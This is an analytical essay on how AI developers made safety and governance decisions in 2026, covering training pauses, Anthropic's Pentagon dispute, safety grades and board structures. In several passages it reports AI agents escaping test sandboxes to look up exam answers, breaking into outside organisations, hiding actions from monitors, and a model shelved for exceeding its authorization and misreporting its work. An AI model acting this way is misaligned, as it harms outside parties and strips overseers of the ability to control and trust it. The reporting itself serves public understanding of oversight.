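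Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the model card, its report on the model's safety tests, until about three weeks later. It had promised governments that it would publish such information. Google called the release experimental and said it had tested the model beforehand, but the public could already use it. Money can't explain the delay, since Google was the richest of the leading developers and publishing on time would have cost it very little.

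### Researchers who left

Some safety researchers have said that they left because of decisions like these. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike then joined Anthropic (Goldman, 2026, *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*).

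Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI a month earlier because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him his shares, which made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back shares that former employees had already earned.

Staff have also left Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team there, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. In September, NDTV reported on Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who left before his shares had vested and warned that AI could kill everyone.

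Public resignations give a one-sided picture, because satisfied employees rarely write open letters and people who join a competitor have a reason to criticise their old employer. The complaints are more believable when people gave up money to make them. Even then, they concern how a company sets priorities, and outsiders usually can't connect them to a particular release. The departures may also affect later decisions, because when the most worried staff leave, fewer people remain to object to the next launch.

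### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and didn't sell it to the public. The company said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave access to about 50 organisations that build or defend widely used software, and offered them up to $100 million of free use so they could fix flaws before criminals had similar tools.

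Anthropic wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction, so its leaders chose it themselves, and they did so before anyone outside the company had used the model to do harm. Anthropic appeared to be ahead in this area, although OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in the same month. The decision fits the argument that a leading developer can use its position to protect others.

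The cost of restricting the model is hard to estimate. Anthropic gave up sales of its best model, but it was short of computing power that spring. Fortune reported in May that the company was renting Elon Musk's data centre to cope with demand. If Anthropic couldn't have served the model to everyone who wanted it, the restriction cost less than it seemed. The company also gained favourable attention and closer relations with large customers.

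Anthropic restricted who could use its models, but this didn't make its own tests safe. At the end of July, it disclosed that three of its models, including the later Mythos 5, had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations dating back to April.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic lost a customer through its dispute with the US military, which also led to lawsuits. The Pentagon had awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. The dispute began when the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses" of Claude, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. In February 2026 Amodei publicly refused to drop Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

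Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and signed the formal determination on 3 March. The Pentagon cancelled the company's military contracts and barred other military contractors from using its technology, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* ("The conflict between the Pentagon and the company that develops Claude"), a 2026 article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul.

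As Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed, OpenAI announced its own agreement, which it said contained similar limits. Goldman reports that Amodei called OpenAI's messaging "safety theater" in a leaked memo to employees. Whoever was right about the terms, the Pentagon could replace Anthropic almost immediately, so the refusal gave Anthropic little control over how the military used AI.

Anthropic could afford to lose the contract. In early March its annualised revenue was about $19 billion, up 36% in two weeks. That increase of roughly $5 billion was at least 25 times the maximum value of the contract. The designation was much more expensive. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars of business, though no court has confirmed that figure.

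The refusal was also narrow. Before the dispute, US forces had reportedly used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. During the dispute, they used a targeting system in Iran that included Claude, according to a Washington Post report that Goldman describes.

#### Two courts, two laws

In August a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. But Hegseth had also relied on a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold his decision under that law (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

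The law firm Steptoe explains the difference in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The California judge read the first law as requiring a bad motive and found that Anthropic had none. The appeals court didn't dispute this, but held that under the second law the Pentagon only had to show that its concern was reasonable. It accepted two incidents as evidence. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it declined to answer, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the second law required malicious intent too.

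Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, writing that no company could keep a promise to develop its products safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could lead to such a designation. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the court to refuse on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

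The dispute is unusual because the two limits mainly protect people outside the company. A selfish developer would want its models to stay under control, but it would have little reason to care whether a government used them for surveillance. The company's refusal is therefore better evidence of benevolence than testing is. The dispute also raises a problem for the idea that models could prevent a power grab by refusing illegal orders, because a developer that trains its models to refuse may lose its government as a customer. In the appeals court, Claude's refusals counted in favour of excluding it.

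### OpenAI slows down in August

On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The agents had used an unknown bug to leave a test environment and look for the answers to a cybersecurity exam, according to *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* (Outlook Business). OpenAI shut down the service that ran code during training and restored it with much stricter controls.

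On 7 August OpenAI also concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, the model it was preparing to release, and it paused some work on the model. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* called this one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model over security concerns.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave these two developments as the company's reasons for slowing down. For two weeks, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks) on its latest models intended for release. It said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

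Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the pause to isolate untrusted code, cut unnecessary access rights and extend automated monitoring to more of its models' work. Staff are expected to stop an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, and says the new standards have caused "significant costs and delays".

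However, OpenAI lost little computing power, because researchers moved to models that the new rules didn't cover. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after it restricted Astra, the number of reinforcement learning chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Those figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

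The reassigned chips can also speed up work on the next model. A company that pauses its most advanced model but trains others at full speed has slowed down less than "pause" suggests.

Altman said capabilities had accelerated and that OpenAI had promised to step in when they began to outpace its safety work (EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*). He also called for common standards across the industry. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, said the company would meet higher safety standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development". The company's managers decided on the pause themselves, without an order from a regulator.

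OpenAI had no comfortable lead when it paused. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Astra went to the top of Epoch's index, but Artificial Analysis placed it five points below Claude Fable 5.1 and behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, according to figures Willison (2026) quoted that day. At the usual pace of progress on Epoch's index, a two-week pause corresponds to about half a point, much less than the uncertainty in a model's score, so a developer in a close race can evidently pause for that long without losing much ground.

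### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused again after 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it stopped training its most capable models and restricted their use inside the company.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of its agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and barred its models from the internet. It said it had found no easy way for agents to escape while hiding from its monitors.

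One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, so the search also helped outsiders. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research reported separately that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

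In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. It said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Customers therefore got a new Astra model two and a half to seven weeks later than planned.

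OpenAI held back a finished product because of how the model behaved, even though the company was losing money, had not closed its funding round, and had rivals level with it. Of OpenAI's decisions, this one comes closest to the evidence that would count most against the selection argument.

But the decision also has a commercial explanation. Businesses don't want an agent that goes beyond its instructions and then misreports what it did, so the fault also made the model a worse product. The replacement was more capable and much cheaper to run. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) ("OpenAI has presented its flagship models GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol") reports that it beat GPT-6 Astra in one test of professional tasks at less than a third of the cost. Skipping one version may therefore have cost OpenAI less than a delay of several weeks suggests. The company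 also did not become more reluctant to release dangerous capabilities. Ordinary subscribers can use both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol, although both are rated critical for cyber risk.

### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's August pause got less attention. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. This followed the three break-ins it had disclosed a month earlier. The pause did not stop Anthropic from releasing a leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, which was available by 3 September. Outsiders can't tell whether the model would otherwise have come sooner or been more capable.

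Meta's decision is harder still to assess. In August, PYMNTS ran the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In mid-September Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He was arguing at the time that the industry didn't need to slow down together because companies could act alone, and the delay supported that argument. Meta earns enough from advertising to easily afford such a delay, but its models had only recently caught up with the leaders. If Meta did give up several weeks while trying to catch up, that would be evidence against the idea that only leaders can be cautious.

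### Why the companies paused

Only the restriction of Mythos Preview and the refusal of the Pentagon's terms clearly came before the harm they were meant to prevent. OpenAI's two training pauses and Anthropic's summer pause followed real break-ins or an escape. The restrictions on Astra and the shelving of GPT-6.1 are less clear cases. OpenAI acted on its own evaluations before those models reached the public, but its agents had already attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI had become much more alert to that kind of behaviour.

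Concern for safety could plausibly explain all these decisions. OpenAI's executives had just learned that their monitoring had failed, and they made the repairs a worried engineer would choose. They also searched for further flaws and published some of what they found, which a company interested only in appearances might have avoided.

Fear of lawsuits and new laws explains the timing equally well. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, and a second attack would have been much harder to defend in court. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) put the slowdown in the same headline as a threat of Senate action by Bernie Sanders. A developer that paused voluntarily could hope to persuade Congress not to impose a pause. Fear of lawsuits and regulation would also be a selfish reason to be careful, and it would disappear if the company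 became too powerful to sue or regulate.

Concern for reputation before a share sale is a weaker explanation. It fits Anthropic's pause in August, since the company published its prospectus two months later and buyers were bound to ask about the break-ins. But Anthropic's longer delay, the six weeks Amodei announced for its next model, came after the sale. OpenAI had ruled out listing in 2026. It still had to impress private investors, but admitting that its agents had escaped again probably didn't help with that.

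OpenAI may also have had a practical reason to repair its training environments, since a developer can't rely on test results if its agents break out of the test to look for the answers. OpenAI would have had to make the repairs even if it cared only about building better models.

These reasons could all have contributed, and public statements can't show which ones did. A pause would be stronger evidence of concern for others if it came before any incident, lasted long enough for a rival to benefit, and covered work that outsiders couldn't see. None of the 2026 training pauses clearly meets all three conditions.

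If AI becomes much more dangerous, whether a developer takes precautions before or after a failure matters more than its motive. OpenAI could learn from the attack on Hugging Face because the damage was limited and people could stop the attack. A developer that takes precautions only after a failure would cope well with problems that begin small, but its precautions would come too late if the first failure were irreversible.

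### Safety grades, money and market position

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades developers twice a year. For the July edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. The scores run from 0 to 4.3. The table covers six of the companies and roughly describes their finances and position.

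| Company | Grade | Score | Main source of money | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Investors and fast-growing sales | Among the three leaders |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Investors and sales, with heavy losses | Among the three leaders |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Alphabet's profits | Among the three leaders |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Advertising profits | Catching up |
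| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | Alibaba's other businesses | Behind |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | SpaceX, its owner | Behind |

The remaining three companies are Z.ai, which got a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral, which both failed.

The companies with more financial slack got lower grades on average. Google, Meta and Alibaba can all pay for AI out of their other businesses, and their scores average 1.4. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had to keep raising money, average almost 2.5. Grades correlate more closely with market position, since the three leaders have the three highest scores.

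The scores don't establish that being ahead makes a company careful. Leading developers have larger safety teams and publish more, which directly raises their scores. A reputation for care could also attract researchers and customers who then help a company take the lead. The Chinese companies work under different disclosure rules. Nine companies are far too few to separate these effects, especially when Z.ai and Alibaba differ by a hundredth of a point.

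The grades also depend on judgement, because each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators. Companies get credit for publishing rules and reports, but eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades don't certify how safely a company's models perform in use. The reviewers' evidence ended on 3 June, before the attack on Hugging Face and every pause that followed, so the index can't show whether those pauses improved anything.

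The reviewers' comments are more useful than the ranking for judging how companies make decisions. They recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its internal Safety Advisory Group. They found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. They also criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", even though it refused the Pentagon's terms. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparation for the most extreme risks.

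Comparing a company with its own earlier results avoids some of the problems of comparing it with other companies. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about three and a half times its revenue in all of 2025, yet it got the same C+ as in the winter edition. OpenAI fell from C+ to C. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also all weakened their promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the industry's voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. Even so, seven weeks later OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their training.

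## Company structures meant to protect the mission

Managers at OpenAI and Anthropic decided on their companies' 2026 pauses themselves. Both companies have unusual rules about who elects the directors and whose interests the directors consider. These rules are meant to protect the mission if investors or managers want something else. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a similar arrangement and didn't get it.

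### What the law asks of directors

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. In an Associated Press report, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain the difference this makes. Musk offered so much more than Twitter's advisers thought it was worth that the directors would have failed in their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, Gadinis says, the directors might have had to consider more than the price.

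According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

Delaware law doesn't prescribe how much weight directors must give each interest, so it permits restraint but doesn't require it. Directors meet their duty if they are well informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that someone of sound judgement would approve. A board that held back a model for nine months of testing would easily meet this standard. A board that read the same test results and released the model the next day would probably meet it too, unless the results were so alarming that no sensible person could defend the release.

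Only shareholders can sue directors for getting the balance wrong. People harmed by a model may be able to sue the company for damages, but they can't sue its directors for neglecting the public. To sue, shareholders need to own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's listing therefore made it possible for many more people to sue, including a well-funded safety campaigner. But an investor who thinks Anthropic is too cautious can sue on the same terms, and the law gives directors so much freedom that either would probably lose.

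There is little experience with public benefit corporations as valuable as Anthropic. The next most valuable listed one, the software maker Veeva Systems, is worth about a thirtieth as much. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She also doubts that people convinced they are working for humanity will ask the right questions about whether they are.

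In 2023, Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its legal form lets directors consider the public but gives them little incentive to do so, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. So it created an unusual stockholder, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company.

### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, who vote as a unit and hold a single share, called Class T. In 2023 Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. In its prospectus, the company still describes the trust as "generally" having the power to elect a majority, but the trust has full control of only three of the seven seats.

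| Seats | Who chooses the directors | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The trust | The trust |
| 3 | Shareholders, with the founders casting 50.1% of the votes | Shareholders, on the same terms |
| 1 | The trust nominates, and the board's nominating committee has to agree | Nobody, unless the nominating committee agrees |

The founders' votes come from another special share, Class F, owned by a company called Founder LLC. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, so any four of them control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Those four can therefore choose three directors even if every other shareholder votes against them.

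The founders will probably control the nominating committee too. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on it, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations but exempts controlled companies. Anthropic qualifies because the trust has so much power over its board, which allows a founder to sit on the committee that limits the trust.

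The trust hasn't always used its power. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), names the directors just before the listing. Shareholders had elected both Amodeis and an investor, Yasmin Razavi. The trust's directors were Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

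The trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher and one of the first trustees, has left. Mowshowitz, writing for thezvi, thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Trustees without technical training can still ask good questions about a model's tests, but they have to rely more on others to judge whether the answers are adequate.

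The founders' special share disappears once most of them have left, and the trust then gains more power. Mowshowitz expects this to happen well after the period in which Anthropic thinks AI will transform the world. If so, the trust will gain that power after the company has made its most important decisions.

### When the trustees want to stop a release

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model in two weeks. The trustees think the tests are inadequate, but the founders want to go ahead.

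The trustees first have to find out that there is a problem. They advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risk and can request outside reviews of its risk reports. They also have a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. But customers normally use Claude on computers that Anthropic owns or rents, so an ordinary release may not count as a transfer. The trustees might then learn about the test results only if the managers choose to tell them.

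They then take their objection to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, who refuses to delay. The trustees can't give him orders or dismiss him, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, so they have to work through the board, which can do both.

The three directors the trust elected don't have to follow its instructions. If one of them disagrees, the trustees can remove that director, but they need to find a replacement before the release date. If all three agree with the trustees and the three directors shareholders elected agree with the founders, the seventh director decides.

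If the seventh director sides with the trustees, the board can order a delay by four votes to three and dismiss Amodei if he ignores the order. If the seventh director sides with the founders, the release goes ahead, and the trust can't change this result by removing that director without the nominating committee's agreement.

If the seventh seat is empty, the board splits three to three, which does not block the plan. Before the listing, the chief executive could usually break a tie. If that rule still applies, Amodei, as chief executive, could cast the deciding vote on his own plan.

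The founders would therefore probably prevail. They run the company, so the model would be released if the board tied or took too long to decide. To stop it, the trustees would need the votes of all three of their own directors and the seventh director within two weeks. The trustees would have a better chance in a long dispute, such as one about whether Anthropic should train a certain kind of model at all, because they would have time to replace directors and persuade the seventh.

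Gadinis similarly told the Associated Press that the trust cannot determine everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of directors if it disagrees with them. He thinks the openness that investors expect of a listed company could be as powerful a check. But investors mostly want information that affects the share price, and a worrying result in a test for scheming may not affect it until much later.

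Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told DT Next that the founders' new powers "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how Anthropic is governed. That description fits most years, when the trustees and the founders will agree, but the changes matter much more in the rare dispute decided by one vote.

The founders are in a much stronger position if they are the ones who want to wait. If they held back the model for nine months and the share price collapsed, public shareholders still couldn't replace a single director without the founders' help, and the trustees would have no shares to lose. Hindustan Times reported that on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to have confidence that Anthropic's systems were safe. Anthropic's structure lets him keep that promise, but it would also make the promise hard for anyone to enforce.

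### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them. In that case, the founders could win a dispute even after the seventh director sided with the trustees.

Anthropic's 2023 announcement of its Long-Term Benefit Trust describes "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the required majority grows over time, so the trust should become harder to change as the technology becomes more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

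loops found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation, as it stood before the listing, that let shareholders override the trust. The provision was presumably in the agreement that set up the trust, which Anthropic had not published by early October. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might restrict which directors the trust can choose.

At its listing, Anthropic created Class E shares for employees other than the founders. These shares have no financial value and carry votes only on "certain limited matters", which Anthropic doesn't name on the prospectus's cover. According to Mowshowitz, employees receive them almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Changing the trust is a plausible use for these votes and would fit the earlier failsafe, but the claim that founders and employees can do it rests on Mowshowitz's reading.

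The founders could largely ignore the trust if the required majority left them needing only a few employees' votes, but not if they needed nine in ten. Employees might side with the trustees, since some have called on Anthropic to train new models more slowly. At OpenAI, though, staff overwhelmingly supported their chief executive against the board.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Altman

Until 2025 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI's for-profit business, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Formally, they had more power than Anthropic's trustees because they could dismiss the chief executive directly. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman and said he had not been consistently candid with them.

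OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove Altman but couldn't make anyone work for his successor. Gioino (2026) recounts in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that nearly all of the company's employees, about 770 people, threatened to move to Microsoft. If they had gone, the board would have controlled a company with few staff, and Microsoft would have had the people who knew how to build the models. The board took Altman back, and Time reports that two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned.

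The evidence is mixed on whether the crisis was a fight between safety and profit, as people often describe it. A law firm's review for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that the old board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. If she is right, the directors had the power to stop the release but didn't know about it beforehand.

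The old board also handled the dismissal badly. It gave staff and investors almost no explanation, so they had little reason to support the decision. A board that published clear evidence of a dangerous model might keep more of its staff. But directors would still have much less independence than their legal powers suggested if they had to win over the employees, the main investor and the customers within a weekend.

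### OpenAI's foundation after 2025

In the October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI's non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, set conditions on the restructuring under their authority to supervise charities.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, required the foundation to keep the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. She also required those directors to consider only the mission on safety and security questions. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. OpenAI must notify Jennings before making significant changes to its governance. California's attorney general,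 Rob Bonta, reached a similar agreement with the company.

In the example of a disputed release, the foundation's committee has much more power than Anthropic's trustees because it can order the company to stop without replacing a director or winning a board vote. An attorney general could also take the foundation to court on the public's behalf if it neglected its charitable purpose. No member of the public can bring such a case against Anthropic's directors.

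Gioino reports that nearly every director of the foundation is also a director of the company. This weakens the foundation's oversight, because the people judging whether the company puts safety first also run the company's board. The attorneys general tried to reduce the overlap by requiring that, within a year, at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the company's board.

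Fried told Gioino that Altman had chosen the current board and that its members are "probably not going to do anything crazy". Fried thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement if the structure makes it hard to list at a good price. Commercial pressure is therefore likely to test the foundation's powers over safety for the first time before OpenAI's planned listing in 2027.

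OpenAI's managers ordered the August 2026 pause themselves, so it doesn't show whether the committee would have acted without them. A committee that can halt a release may still make managers more careful, but outsiders would find it hard to tell such a committee from one that simply approves everything.

Musk tried to undo the restructuring in court, arguing that OpenAI had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he had given it money. Former directors testified that Altman had misled them, but a federal jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026. The verdict left the new structure in place, but it is not evidence that the foundation would stand up to the company's managers.

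### Guardians who act and lose

Fried and Reiter (2026) worry that people appointed to protect a mission can damage it by acting. Their paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, draws a comparison with the ice-cream company.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. They chose their own successors, and Unilever couldn't easily remove them. In 2021 they announced that the company would not renew its Israeli partner's licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and seven American states sold pension-fund holdings in Unilever. Unilever's shares fell by more than a fifth in six months, although an unpopular takeover bid also hurt them. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream.

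Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors wanted to remove a chief executive they didn't trust, but he is still there, and those directors and many of the most safety-minded researchers have left. Gioino notes that when Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, another former OpenAI executive, started their own companies, neither gave outsiders similar powers.

Fried preferred Anthropic's arrangement because a supermajority of investors could abolish the trust. Speaking before the listing, he expected the trustees to push for safety but back off if investors strongly objected, which would spare both sides a crisis like OpenAI's. But investors are most likely to object strongly when a safety measure is extremely expensive, and Anthropic created the trust to deal with extreme events. If the trustees back off in that situation, they protect the company from a bad dispute but do little for anyone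 else.

Fried is right that a failed intervention can leave a company less careful than before. But his evidence comes from only two cases, one of them at an ice cream company, and neither shows what would have happened if the directors had done nothing. OpenAI might have lost the same researchers a year later. Its directors might also have succeeded with better preparation, such as a public explanation and a successor the staff already supported.

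### DeepMind asks Google for independence

Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's founders had asked for an ethics board and a ban on military use of their technology, and over the following years they negotiated for more independence from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that their ideas had included a legal structure used by non-profit groups, because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing.

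DeepMind was well funded, but the money came from Alphabet, the owner whose control it wanted to limit. Alphabet covered DeepMind's large losses and in 2019 wrote off £1.1 billion that it owed. DeepMind had no shares of its own to sell, and to become independent it would have had to find someone else to pay for its research or persuade Google to keep funding a laboratory it no longer controlled.

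In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group and put Demis Hassabis in charge of both. This gave him more influence inside Google but tied his laboratory more closely to the company's products. In February 2025 Google removed from its published principles its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, which also ended the founders' early condition. Hassabis defended the change. He and James Manyika, another Google executive, attributed it partly to global competition for AI leadership.

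Google's refusal to make DeepMind independent doesn't show that Google would be careless if it had a long lead over other developers. Alphabet has enough money to delay a model, and its managers could order a delay without consulting a trust or a foundation. Independence would have freed DeepMind from Google's control, but it might also have left Hassabis and his colleagues with fewer people to answer to.

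### Four tests of who is in charge

The table compares the three developers on four tests, starting with who can stop a release.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release? | Managers, or a majority of the board | Managers, the company's board, or the foundation's safety committee | Managers at DeepMind or Alphabet |
| Who can remove them? | The board can dismiss managers. The trust and the founders each control three board seats | The company's board can dismiss managers, and the foundation can remove that board | Alphabet's managers and board |
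| What information do overseers get? | The trustees get notice of some actions and can request outside reviews | The safety committee's chair attends the company's board meetings | Alphabet's managers and board get internal reports |
| What do they lose by acting? | Founders lose share value. Trustees risk a fight that could cost them their powers | The foundation's stake falls in value, and staff may leave | Managers risk their jobs, and Alphabet loses revenue |

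OpenAI's foundation has the strongest formal power to stop a release, but most of its directors share responsibility for the company they oversee. Anthropic's trustees are more clearly separate from the business but have less power over it. Google DeepMind has no comparable outside body. Its managers answer to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the shareholder votes.

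Overseers at all these companies depend on managers for information. The right to attend a meeting or receive a report helps only if someone discloses the bad news there. Anthropic's trustees can ask an outsider to check the company's risk reports, but the outsider must rely on what Anthropic provides. Direct access to test results and the staff who ran the tests would be more useful than another vote on the board.

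The cost of acting varies widely. Each Anthropic founder holds more than 240 million shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offer price, those shares were worth about $20 billion. If a long pause cut the price by 10%, each founder would lose about $2 billion on paper. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, so perhaps $400 million of that would be their own loss. That is a lot of money, but someone with billions left may not care much about it, especially if they think the alternative is a catastrophe.

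Anthropic's trustees would lose no money if a pause lowered the company's value, but the OpenAI Foundation would lose money because it owns a large part of OpenAI. When OpenAI restructured, that stake was worth more than $100 billion, so a 10% fall in value would cost the foundation at least $10 billion that it could have spent on charity. Even an unselfish director could therefore favor letting a release go ahead, believing that a costly pause would harm good causes.

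### Protection from investors and from founders

Anthropic's founder share protects the company from investors very well, but it also protects the founders from investors who have good reason to complain. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes Anthropic as calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Giving them control makes safety decisions easier if that judgement is right, but if it is wrong, or becomes wrong, only the trust can check them, and it needs one more director than it can choose alone.

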